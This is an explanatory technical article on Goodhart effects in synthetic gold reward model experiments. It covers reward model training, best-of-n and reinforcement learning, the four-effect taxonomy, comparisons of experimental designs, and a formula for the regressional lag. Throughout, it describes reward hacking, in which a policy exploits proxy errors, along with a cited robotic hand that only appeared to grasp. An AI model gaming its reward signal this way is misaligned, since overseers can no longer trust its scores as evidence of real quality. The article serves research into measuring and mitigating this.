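# Which Goodhart effects appear in experiments with synthetic gold reward models

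## The experiment and the four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart gave the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The law applies in machine learning whenever developers optimise a score that stands in for something harder to measure.

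In a synthetic gold reward model experiment, researchers create this problem deliberately. They treat one large model's scores as the truth and train a smaller model to imitate them. They then train a language model to score well on the smaller model and track how the true score changes. The two scores eventually diverge, and they can do so for different reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these reasons into four effects: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one effect may do nothing for another.

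### Reward models

Developers of chat assistants want responses that people find helpful, but having a person judge every response is slow and costly. So they train a reward model, a language model with an added output that gives each response a single number. Each training example contains two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the judge preferred.

The usual recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each response has a latent score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b depends on the two scores:

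P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes no probability, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also notes that pairwise data identify only reward differences. Plotting two reward models on one chart therefore requires choosing a common zero first.

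### Two ways to optimise, and a measure of how much

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. The simplest way to optimise it against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires only extra sampling and doesn't change the policy. Reinforcement learning does change it. Over many rounds, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

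Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the initial policy to the optimised one. This is the average, over responses from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under that policy than under the initial one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling, gives a special case. If someone keeps sampling from the initial policy until a response lands in a chosen subset, the KL distance is minus the log of the subset's probability. Sampling until a response is in the top 1% therefore gives a KL distance of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

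For best-of-n there is a formula, and its derivation is short. Give each response its percentile u under the reward model, from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniform percentile, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL distance is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

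With n = 1,000, this comes to about 5.9 nats. The distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000.

The formula gives an upper bound on the true KL distance. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a toy model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n picks the better output every time, so the true KL distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is usually a fair assumption for long free-form answers but may not be for one-word answers.

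Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. They concluded that KL distance works well for comparisons within one method but poorly for comparisons across methods. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when compared by proxy score.

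### The 2022 design

Gao and his co-authors, all at OpenAI, wanted to measure how badly optimisation against a reward model goes wrong. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a gold reward model in place of humans. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its instruction-following system. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels, and dropped two smaller proxies that scored barely better than chance. Most runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, and a smaller set compared it with one of 6 billion. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the policies had first learned to imitate human demonstrations.

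The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The team always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, whereas a human panel would sometimes prefer the worse of two close responses. They had tried drawing the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, but the results were noisier. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% to measure how well each proxy predicted which response the gold model would score higher, and used the other 90,000 for training.

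These labels record which response won but not by how much, so a proxy trained on them produces scores with a distorted scale. After the experiments, the team therefore put the scores on a common scale. They shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, gave the gold scores unit variance, and rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's graded preferences on a validation set. This doesn't affect best-of-n, because shifting and stretching a set of scores doesn't change which response ranks first. With a common scale, it is meaningful to subtract a response's gold score from its proxy score to get the proxy error.

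They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-n and Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the commonly used penalty for diverging from the initial policy to zero, except in one set of runs that tested its effect.

As optimisation proceeds, the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score rises with it at first, then reaches a peak and falls.

The stretch beyond the peak is called overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance, and based much of their later interpretation on the terms of those curves.

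Their appendix includes one prompt that gives a feel for the process, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy chose among responses from the 1.2-billion-parameter policy:

| n | Response the proxy ranked highest | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
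| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, while the gold score goes up, down and up again. The team warned that single questions do not follow the clean trend that appears in averages over many. An experiment with only a handful of prompts can easily miss the peak or show a false one. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer. The experiment defines gold scores as the truth, and how well any labels match what people intend is a separate problem.

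The design is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They started from the same rise and fall, and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, which is about 8 nats by the formula.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The taxonomy predates these experiments and is not specific to language models. Garrabrant listed the four mechanisms in an earlier discussion, which Manheim and Garrabrant expanded, adding subdivisions. They describe a system with many possible states, each with a value on the goal, G, and a value on a measurable proxy, M. The "regulator", whoever does the optimising, cannot see G and so keeps only the states where M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship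 between M and G collapse. In a gold reward model experiment, the states are responses, G is the gold score and M is the proxy score.

**Regressional Goodhart** requires only an imperfect proxy. In the model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A state with a high M probably has both a high G and high noise, so choosing by M selects for both. If G and the noise have equal variance, a state two points above average on the proxy is expected to be only one point above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall recruits will tend to be better players, but not by as much as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In their model, the expected goal value still rises whenever the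 proxy does, so the effect makes gains smaller than the proxy suggests but does no harm.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares this effect to extrapolation and the regressional effect to interpolation. Extremal Goodhart has two forms, and the difference between them will matter for reward models.

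In model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is too simple, or based on too few observations, to capture it outside the range of the data. Manheim and Garrabrant's formula amounts to a straight-line approximation of the goal around an observed state, and their machine learning example is a low-degree polynomial that fits well only where the higher terms are small. Suppose the goal is G = s − 0.1s² and all the observations lie between s = 0 and s = 1, where the proxy M = s fits to within 0.1. At s = 5, the proxy is 5 and the goal is at its maximum of 2.5. Raising s further increases the proxy but lowers the goal, and at s = 10 the proxy is 10 and the goal is zero. Observations over a wider range and a more flexible model would have prevented this error.

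In regime change, the relationship between the metric M and the goal is different in the extreme region. In the model, the goal equals M + x when M is at or below a breakpoint a, and M + y when M is above it. If y is much lower than x, the goal drops suddenly when selection pushes M past a. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, the relationship between measured speed and storm damage changes at that limit. Even someone who knew the relationship below the breakpoint perfectly could not predict the change, because y can't be inferred from observations there.

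**Causal Goodhart** is different in kind because it requires an intervention. The regulator sees that proxy and goal go together, acts on the system to raise the proxy, and so breaks the connection. In the starkest model, the regulator sets the proxy M directly, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register and the pupils know no more than before. The regulator may also act on something that lies between goal and proxy, or on a cause that both share. For example, general test-taking skill is one reason why scores on two tests agree, and if a teacher drills that skill, a score on one test becomes a weaker guide to the other. Causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator has an accurate model. Someone who builds windmills using an accurate model of wind speeds can still invalidate it, because many windmills in one place slow the wind.

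A college that admits applicants with high grades selects among existing grades without changing them. If the admitted students do worse than their grades suggested, the effect is regressional or extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant state that this holds even when the regulator is wrong about the causal structure. With selection alone, a causal mistake produces a worse regressional effect or an extremal one. Best-of-n is also selection alone, but it is less obvious whether reinforcement learning is.

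**Adversarial Goodhart** involves an agent with its own goals that responds to the regulator's use of the proxy. The best-known illustration is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. One of the simple models shows how an agent can turn a selection process to its own ends without paying or persuading anybody. The regulator's proxy is M = G + X, where X is some irrelevant quantity. The agent knows this and moves first, keeping states in which the product of X and its own goal is high. When the regulator then selects for high M, it also tends to select for high values of X and of the agent's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several subtypes, all of which involve an agent whose aims differ from the regulator's. The agent may work through any of the other three mechanisms.

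### One set of names, several uses

Gao and colleagues applied this taxonomy to their own results in section 4.2. They interpreted part of the gold score's shortfall relative to the proxy score as regressional Goodhart, and expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for the gold score's eventual fall. They thought a causal effect would look much like a regressional one in their data. They expected no adversarial effects, because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. These attributions rest largely on argument, since none of the experiments removed one effect while keeping the others.

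They also changed the definitions slightly. They call causal Goodhart a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and say it occurs when *selecting* on a correlated feature, such as answer length, fails to raise the gold score. Under the 2018 definition, selection cannot produce causal Goodhart.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) credits the 2018 taxonomy but departs further from its definitions. It defines "regressional" as a correlation that holds on the training distribution and degrades under optimisation pressure, which the original taxonomy would class as extremal. It uses "extremal" to mean that past some threshold more optimisation makes the true outcome worse. This describes an observed pattern rather than a mechanism, so every falling gold curve counts as extremal, whatever its cause. Its "adversarial" covers any optimiser that actively exploits the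 gap between proxy and goal, so ordinary reinforcement learning might qualify even without a rival agent.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) divides the four effects in another way, separating benign drift of a proxy from optimisation that targets the gap between the proxy and the true objective. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "Goodharting" for the whole pattern of early improvement followed by decline. Under that definition, a purely regressional shortfall, where the gold score lags but never drops, would not count as Goodharting.

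From here on, the four names have their 2018 meanings. "Overoptimisation" describes how the gold score behaves, whatever the cause, while "extremal" is a claim about the cause. A curve that bends downwards alone does not establish that claim.

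## List the errors the setup can contain

An experiment's design limits what can go wrong in it. For example, mislabelling can't explain a result if every training label agrees with the gold model, and the policy can't have corrupted the proxy's training if the proxy stays fixed during optimisation. Diagnosis therefore starts before the first run, with a list of every way the proxy could come to disagree with the gold model.

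Experiments since the 2022 original vary widely in design. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the original with openly available models and added mislabelled comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method that gives a response less weight when a small change to the proxy would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it.

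*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses proxies that read two responses and write out which is better, instead of scoring each one. The policies write short stories and learn by online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy writes two stories, the proxy picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

In the table, hard labels always mark the response with the higher gold score as the winner. For sampled labels, the winner is drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and flipped labels are hard labels that the experimenters reversed.

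| Design choice | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues | Aouad and colleagues | Ono and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model | 6B, from InstructGPT | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | 70B, Nemotron | 8B, Skywork; or GPT-4.1 Nano | 32B, Qwen3 |
| Proxy size | 3M to 3B | 7M to 1.3B | 0.6B to 4B | 1B to 3B in the main runs | 0.6B to 14B |
| Training comparisons | 90,000, fewer in a data sweep | 46,000, fewer in a data sweep | 600 to 300,000 | 116,000 to 2.3 million (summaries) | About 21,800 |
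| Labels | Hard | Hard, or 25% flipped | Hard, or sampled | Gold model's choice | Gold model's verdict |
| Who wrote the compared responses | Initial policy | Initial policy | Initial policy | Initial policy | People |
| Gold and proxy from one model family | Yes, GPT-3 | No | No | No | Yes, Qwen3 |
| Optimisation | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | Best-of-n, reweighting of samples | Reinforcement learning | Online DPO |
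| Proxy retrained during optimisation | No | No | No | No | No |
| What the policy can influence | Its own text | Its own text | Its own text | Its own text | Its own text |

### What the proxy learns from

The most obvious entry is the number of comparisons, but experiments increase it in different ways. Aouad and colleagues add prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest set of 600 comparisons covers two prompts and their largest covers 1,000. In the summarisation task of Ono and colleagues, the smallest set has one comparison for each of 116,000 prompts, and the larger sets add comparisons for the same prompts. A proxy trained on little data therefore sees few prompts in the first design but few comparisons per prompt in the second, so its errors may occur on different inputs.

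Wrong labels also follow different patterns. Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in one of their two datasets because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They don't mention making errors more likely when the two responses were close. Sampled labels are wrong mainly on close pairs. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the sampled labels differ from the hard labels, which is more than the 25% in the deliberately mislabelled dataset.

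A proxy can also misjudge the policy's text because its training examples came from a different source. In four of the designs, the initial policy wrote the compared responses, so the proxy is trained on the kind of text it first has to score, and only optimisation moves the policy away from those examples. Raychev and colleagues instead trained their proxies on human-written Reddit stories labelled by the gold model. Their policies' stories are machine-generated from the first step, before any optimisation. If such a proxy misjudges them, the experimenter can't assume that optimisation moved the stories away from the proxy's training examples.

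### How the proxy compares with the gold model

A proxy much smaller than the gold model may be unable to represent what the gold model rewards, however many labels it gets. Coste and colleagues explain that experimenters usually make the gold model much larger to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to represent. The gold model is between 2 and 2,000 times the size of the proxy in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, and between about 18 and 117 times in that of Aouad and colleagues. These ratios are only rough guides when the two models come from different families, because pretraining also affects what a model of a given size can represent. Having too few labels can produce similar errors, so experimenters have to vary both proxy size and the number of labels to tell the two causes apart. Gao and colleagues did this for best-of-n by combining every proxy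 size with every amount of data.

Shared pretraining could hide errors, because a proxy and a gold model that learned from the same text may misjudge the same responses, and the experiment will record no proxy error where they agree. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their synthetic setting might not carry over to the real world. The proxy and the policy also share a model family in all five designs, and Ono and colleagues build each proxy on the same base model as its policy. These experiments therefore can't show whether training a policy against a proxy from another family would expose different errors.

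Chance in training can also cause errors in the proxy. Coste and colleagues usually trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. When five such proxies give a response clearly different scores, most of them must be wrong, and an experimenter can see this without consulting the gold model. This check can't detect errors that all five share.

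### What happens during optimisation

All five experiments freeze the proxy before optimisation starts. The policy can keep exploiting any error it finds for the rest of the run, since nobody collects gold labels on the new responses. Gao and colleagues considered periodic retraining only in a calculation that assumed the coefficients of their fitted curves would stay the same from one round to the next. Despite its name, online DPO also uses a frozen proxy, which judges fresh comparisons as the policy writes new responses.

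The list should also include any use of gold scores outside the final measurement. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for each method they compared by its win rate under the gold model. The policy never trained on those scores, but choosing settings this way mildly selected for a high gold score. An experimenter who wants to measure how far the gold score falls when it doesn't guide any choices should fix the settings without consulting the gold model.

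### When the proxy is a written rubric

Some experiments have a gold judge but don't train the proxy on its labels. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions. Their proxy was a written list of criteria for each question. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini marked each criterion met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, gpt-4o-mini and a stronger model, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger model's grade was the gold score.

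The errors in this design come from the wording of the criteria and from the weaker judge giving credit too easily. They can't come from noisy or scarce labels, because the design has no training comparisons. For example, a policy can meet a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, regardless of what follows. A more specific criterion or a stricter judge might help.

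Yang and colleagues warn that their gold judge is not ground truth, so they don't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, only whether the scores move apart during training. Both judges apply the same criteria to the evaluation answers, so if the criteria leave out some aspect of quality, both scores may fail to reflect it.

### Why label noise and proxy error differ

In these experiments, "noise" can mean label noise or proxy error. Label noise occurs in the training data when the recorded winner is not the response with the higher gold score. Proxy error occurs when the finished proxy scores a response too high or too low.

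Suppose a response has a gold score of 0.5 and a proxy score of 1.3 on the common scale, so the proxy error is 0.8. A standard reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so averaging a thousand scores of this response still gives an error of 0.8. The error looks like noise only across many responses, because it is positive for some and negative for others. Gao and colleagues use "noise" in this sense when they model the proxy score as the gold score plus independent noise. Their hard labels contained no label noise, so label noise cannot explain the gap between their proxy and gold scores.

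Label noise behaves differently because separate mistakes can cancel. Take two responses that an experimenter compares with many others. One has a higher gold score than 80% of its rivals and the other than 60%. If a random 25% of the labels are flipped, the share of comparisons that a response can expect to win is:

expected share = 0.25 + 0.5 × true share

The two responses now have expected win rates of 65% and 55%. Their order is the same, but the gap has halved. With 100 comparisons for each response, the random flips will put the two in the wrong order about one time in 20. With 10,000 each, this will almost never happen.

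Aouad and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sampled labels. In their construction, an annotator compares every pair in a fixed set of responses once, and each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the set grows, the average gap in gold score between the best response and the one with the most wins shrinks towards zero.

Label noise averages out less easily in their experiment than in their proof, because each response appears in only one comparison and no other label on that response can correct a wrong one. Mistakes can cancel only across responses that the proxy treats as similar. The team suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons in practice before the noise averages out. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons is no substitute, because the wrong labels stay wrong. Coste and colleagues train each proxy for five passes over the data, so it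 is trained on every flipped label five times.

Label noise reduces the information the proxy gets from each comparison. If the two responses are equally likely to win beforehand, a hard label supplies one bit. A label with a 25% chance of being flipped supplies about 0.19 bits, so it takes at least five such labels to match one hard label. In a finite dataset, this loss tends to make the proxy less accurate. Removing the noise still leaves the errors that come from too few comparisons, too small a proxy or unfamiliar text.

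Unlike hard or flipped labels, a large sample of sampled labels carries information about how much higher the better response's gold score is. A dataset in which a third of the labels are "wrong" can therefore contain information that a perfectly consistent one lacks.

Unlike most proxies, the "Thinking" judges used by Raychev and colleagues don't always give the same response the same score. They write out a chain of randomly sampled reasoning before the verdict, so the same judge may pick story A on one run and story B on the next. A majority vote over many runs would reduce this randomness, but it wouldn't correct a judge that usually picks the wrong story. The order of the two stories can also affect the verdict. During policy training, the team asks for one verdict in each order and discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.

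### What none of the designs contains

No person judges responses during any of the five experiments. Human judgement shaped some of the gold models beforehand (Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, for instance), but the experiments treat the gold models' scores as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to match what they want, much as a robotic hand in earlier research, which the team cites, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Random label flips don't reproduce this kind of mistake, because a labeller who is impressed by appearances errs in a consistent direction that a policy could learn to exploit.

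As far as the papers show, the experiments also lack an agent with a goal of its own. Training and best-of-n selection both favour higher proxy scores, and none of the teams gave a policy a separate aim. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, with no access to anything outside the conversation. It can't edit a stored score, change the proxy's parameters or choose which comparisons go into the training data, so it can only get a higher score by writing different text.

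## Measure the regressional effect

Gao and colleagues start from Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional effect and derive a formula for the expected gold score at each proxy score. An experimenter can use the formula to calculate how far the gold score should lag behind the proxy score, then compare the result with the data.

### The shrinkage formula

Let X be the gold score, Z the noise and P = X + Z the proxy score, with all three averaging zero for the initial policy. If X and Z are independent and both are normally distributed, then:

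expected gold score = b × proxy score, where b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

To prove this, we split the gold score into b times the proxy score and a remainder, X = bP + R. The covariance of R with P is Cov(X, P) − b·Var(P). Because the noise is independent of the gold score, Cov(X, P) is Var(X), and Var(P) is Var(X) + Var(Z). The value of b above therefore makes the covariance zero. R and P are both weighted sums of the independent normal variables X and Z, so zero covariance implies that they are independent. The expected value of R is then zero for any value of P, so the expected gold score given P is bP.

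Suppose the gold variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.5. Then b is 2/3, so on average two-thirds of any lead in proxy score is a lead in gold score and one-third is noise. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The proxy's standard deviation is √1.5, or about 1.22, so the response picked by best-of-1,000 has an average proxy score of 3.97 and an average gold score of two-thirds of that, or 2.65.

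| n | Proxy score of the pick | Gold score of the pick | Gold score if selecting on gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.72 | 3.14 | 3.85 |

The gold score rises in every row. The lag grows too, but only in proportion to the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also cover noise that isn't normal but always stays within some distance δ of its average. The same formula then holds with an error that becomes negligible compared with Var(Z) as δ shrinks to zero. A proxy score of c could come from a gold score slightly below c with positive noise, or slightly above c with negative noise. When c is above average, the lower gold scores are more common, so the noise is more likely to be positive. Over a short interval the density of the gold scores is nearly a straight line, which makes the expected noise about c·Var(Z)/Var(X).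 Subtracting this from c gives the formula's answer, apart from terms much smaller than Var(Z).

This approximation is for a fixed proxy score and can fail when that score is extreme. For example, if noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, its variance is 0.083 and the formula predicts a lag of 0.77 at a proxy score of 10, but the true lag can't exceed the maximum noise of 0.5.

### When the gold score must keep rising

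Gao and colleagues conclude that if the regressional effect were the only Goodhart effect, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Their gold scores eventually fell, so they infer that either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or another Goodhart effect also occurred.

Part of this conclusion holds under weaker assumptions. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the noise is independent and normal, the expected gold score never falls as the proxy score rises, for any distribution of bounded gold scores. At each proxy score, the slope of the expected gold score equals the variance of the gold scores among responses with that proxy score, divided by the noise variance, so it can't be negative.

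The slope can change, though. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. With a distribution like this, responses with very high proxy scores tend to have similar gold scores, so the slope flattens towards the top. A straight line fitted to ordinary responses would overestimate the gold score of the best-of-n pick, even if independent normal noise were the proxy's only error.

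Whether the noise is independent of the gold score matters more. Gui and colleagues simulated normal noise whose variance was largest for responses with low gold scores. Proxy scores then vary most among bad responses, so these fill the top ranks when many responses are sampled. The gold score fell in four of the six simulations of this kind, and in the worst case the response picked from 512 was worse than a random one. In one of those four, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 83%. Heavy-tailed noise can also make the gold score fall, even when the noise is independent of the gold score.

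### How too few labels produce the same pattern

A linear example shows how a reward model's error can meet the formula's assumptions about noise, even though the error on any one response is fixed. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a more general version of this example in *From Curiosity to Caution* to analyse best-of-n.

Describe each response by a list of features, which are independent standard normal variables across the initial policy's responses. The gold score is a weighted sum of them, with a weight vector w of length 1. The proxy is also a weighted sum, but training has produced the weights w + e, where e is an error at right angles to w. The proxy score is then:

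proxy score = w·x + e·x = gold score + e·x

Across many responses, the second term is normally distributed with variance |e|², and because e is at right angles to w, it is independent of the gold score. It therefore meets every assumption of the shrinkage formula, and the slope of gold on proxy is:

b = 1 / (1 + |e|²)

For example, suppose the gold score equals the first feature, and the proxy equals the gold score plus 0.7 times a second feature that doesn't affect the gold score. The squared length of the error is then 0.49, which gives almost exactly the numbers in the table.

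A finite set of comparisons can leave such an error even when every label is right, because a hard label only shows which of two responses has the higher weighted sum. Many weight vectors fit all the labels in a small dataset, and the one that training finds is unlikely to be w. With more comparisons, fewer vectors fit. If extra data cut the squared error from 0.5 to 0.125, b would rise from 0.67 to 0.89, and the gold score of the best-of-1,000 pick would rise from 2.65 to 3.06.

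This proxy's only flaw is that it was fitted to too few observations. It has the right form, its labels contain no noise, and its relation to the gold score is the same for extreme responses as for ordinary ones. Here the shortage causes a purely regressional effect, but too few observations can also cause extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency. An experimenter who traces a proxy's errors to too few labels still has to find out which of the two effects they produce.

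Yu and colleagues instead attribute the error to features that the proxy's training data failed to cover. In their linear model, the expected gold score of the best-of-n response is a fixed fraction of what selecting on gold would achieve, and it rises with n. They present the model as an idealised account of reward hacking, in which a larger n makes the chosen responses worse, but it reproduces the lag but not the decline that they observed in experiments.

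### Two measures of the loss

Two quantities measure the effect of the noise. The gap is the selected response's proxy score minus its gold score. The shortfall is how much higher the gold score would have been if the response had been selected by gold score instead of proxy score. At n = 1,000 in the example, the gap is 1.32 and the shortfall is 0.59.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the gap for systems that test several candidate changes and keep the one with the best measured result. The gap equals (1 − b) times the standard deviation of the measured scores times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, or 1/3 × 1.22 × 3.24 in the example. The paper links this result to two older ideas from outside machine learning, the "optimizer's curse" in decision analysis and the breeder's equation, in which the offspring of selected animals inherit only part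 of their parents' advantage.

Rescaling the proxy can remove the gap between its scores and the gold scores. A proxy is calibrated if the responses it scores s have an average gold score of s. In the example, multiplying every proxy score by 2/3 calibrates the proxy. The best-of-1,000 pick then has an average proxy score of 2.65, equal to its average gold score. But rescaling doesn't change which response is picked, so the shortfall is still 0.59.

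A proof by Aouad and colleagues contains a more general version of this. Their theoretical proxy gives each response its expected gold score given all the labels. For any policy that chooses responses using only the labels and the prompt, the average proxy score equals the average gold score, however hard the policy optimises. This doesn't require a linear relationship or normal noise, but it does require a proxy that makes perfect use of its labels, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

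An ordinary calibration check is weaker evidence, because a proxy can be calibrated on average across ordinary responses and still overrate the few that best-of-n selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) similarly finds that when people use a model both to choose a decision and to estimate its benefit, calibrated predictions aren't enough to rule out spurious gains, even if the data come from a randomised trial.

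The shortfall is better measured as a ratio. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) divide the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model directly with the same settings. In the normal model, this ratio equals the correlation between proxy and gold scores, so every row of the example's table gives 0.82, apart from rounding. If the ratio falls as n increases, at least one assumption of the normal model is wrong. For best-of-n, this check needs no new responses, because the experimenter can pick again from the same draws using the gold scores.

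The normal model also predicts how often proxy and gold agree on which of two responses is better. If their correlation is ρ, they agree on a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, which is 80% in the example. Held-out accuracy would then be enough to predict the whole shortfall.

Wen and colleagues found that a proxy reward model's accuracy only partly predicted its gain ratio. They trained ten reward models of 8 billion parameters on labels that disagreed to varying degrees, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies of similar accuracy could give quite different results. The test responses came from a range of other models, but this probably doesn't explain the imperfect correlation, because using responses from the policy's own starting model lowered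 the best-of-n figure to 0.64. These results suggest that proxy errors differ in ways that a single noise variance can't describe.

### What rescaling did to the 2022 results

The gap in a published chart depends on how the researchers scaled the proxy. After the runs, Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant to match the gold model's graded preferences.

When the score differences are small, the best constant is approximately the slope of gold on proxy, because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight there. For larger differences, the best constant is somewhat smaller than the slope, because responses with the same lead on the proxy have varying leads on gold, and averaging their probabilities pulls the prediction towards 50%. In both cases, rescaling removes most or all of the gap that independent normal noise would cause.

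This complicates how Gao and colleagues measure the regressional effect. They take it from the difference between the proxy's slope and the alpha coefficient, which is the linear part of the gold curve. If independent normal noise were the only problem, their rescaled proxy scores would roughly match the gold scores or fall slightly below them, so the measure would be near zero or negative even though the shortfall could be large. A rescaled proxy score well above the gold score suggests a problem that wasn't visible in the validation set, such as errors on responses rarer than any it contained.

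Rescaling also makes the proxy error depend on the gold score. In the example, the original error is independent of the gold score, but multiplying the proxy score by 2/3 makes good responses score too low on average and bad ones too high. A plot of proxy error against gold score then slopes downwards, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the original error was not independent.

### A procedure for best-of-n

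The slope of gold on proxy takes the scaling into account automatically. If someone halves the proxy scores, the slope doubles and the predicted gold score stays the same. The steps are:

1. Draw new responses from the initial policy, using prompts that played no part in training or rescaling the proxy, and score them with both models. On its own training responses, the proxy may look more accurate than it is.
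2. For each prompt, subtract the average proxy score from the proxy scores and the average gold score from the gold scores. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so if the proxy overrates all of them by two points, this doesn't affect the choice.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts gold from proxy. Its slope is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy scores. The reverse regression, of proxy on gold, has a slope of 1 in the example however noisy the proxy is.
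4. On a second set of responses, find the average proxy score of the best-of-n pick and multiply it by the slope. This is the predicted gold score.
5. Subtract the prediction from the pick's actual average gold score, and resample the prompts to see how much the result varies.

In the example, with 128 prompts and 100 responses to each, sampling error in the slope changes the predicted gold score of 2.65 by only about 0.02. The measured gold score is less certain, because averaging a single best-of-1,000 pick for each of 128 prompts leaves a standard error of about 0.06. A difference of less than 0.1 between the predicted and measured scores could therefore be sampling error.

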